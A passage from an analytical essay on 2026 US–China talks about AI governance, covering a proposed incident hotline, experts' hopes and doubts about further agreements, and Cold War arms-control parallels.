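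Trump has rejected that kind of limit. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" the technology. His promise of joint guardrails in November was a change of tone. It came as cyber outages and opposition to new data centres were causing him trouble at home. But he could keep that promise by agreeing on tests or alerts, without slowing any American company.

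China publicly calls for both governing and developing AI. When the two countries agreed in May to hold talks, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said they should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Beijing also has reason to resist a slowdown while it is behind.

### A first step, or as far as relations allow

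LaRoche called the hotline "a step in the right direction". Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the most realistic early goal was for each country to explain which risks worried it and what it could do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but said that a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. In China, Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

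Others doubt that much will follow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, said the Shenzhen summit would not change the American decision to compete with China (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

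Cold War history gives the optimists some support. The superpowers agreed on the hotline less than seven weeks before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and on rules for ships a day before the ABM Treaty. But the small agreements probably did not cause the large ones. Fear after the missile crisis explains much of what happened in 1963, and détente explains much of what happened in 1972. Both treaties also dealt with weapons that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. In 2026 the two presidents are on friendly terms, but relations over technology are poor and most methods of checking AI are not ready. For now, the sceptics are more likely to be right about a treaty, though an incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if it led to no further agreements.

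The two governments do not appear to have reached any further agreement on AI by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
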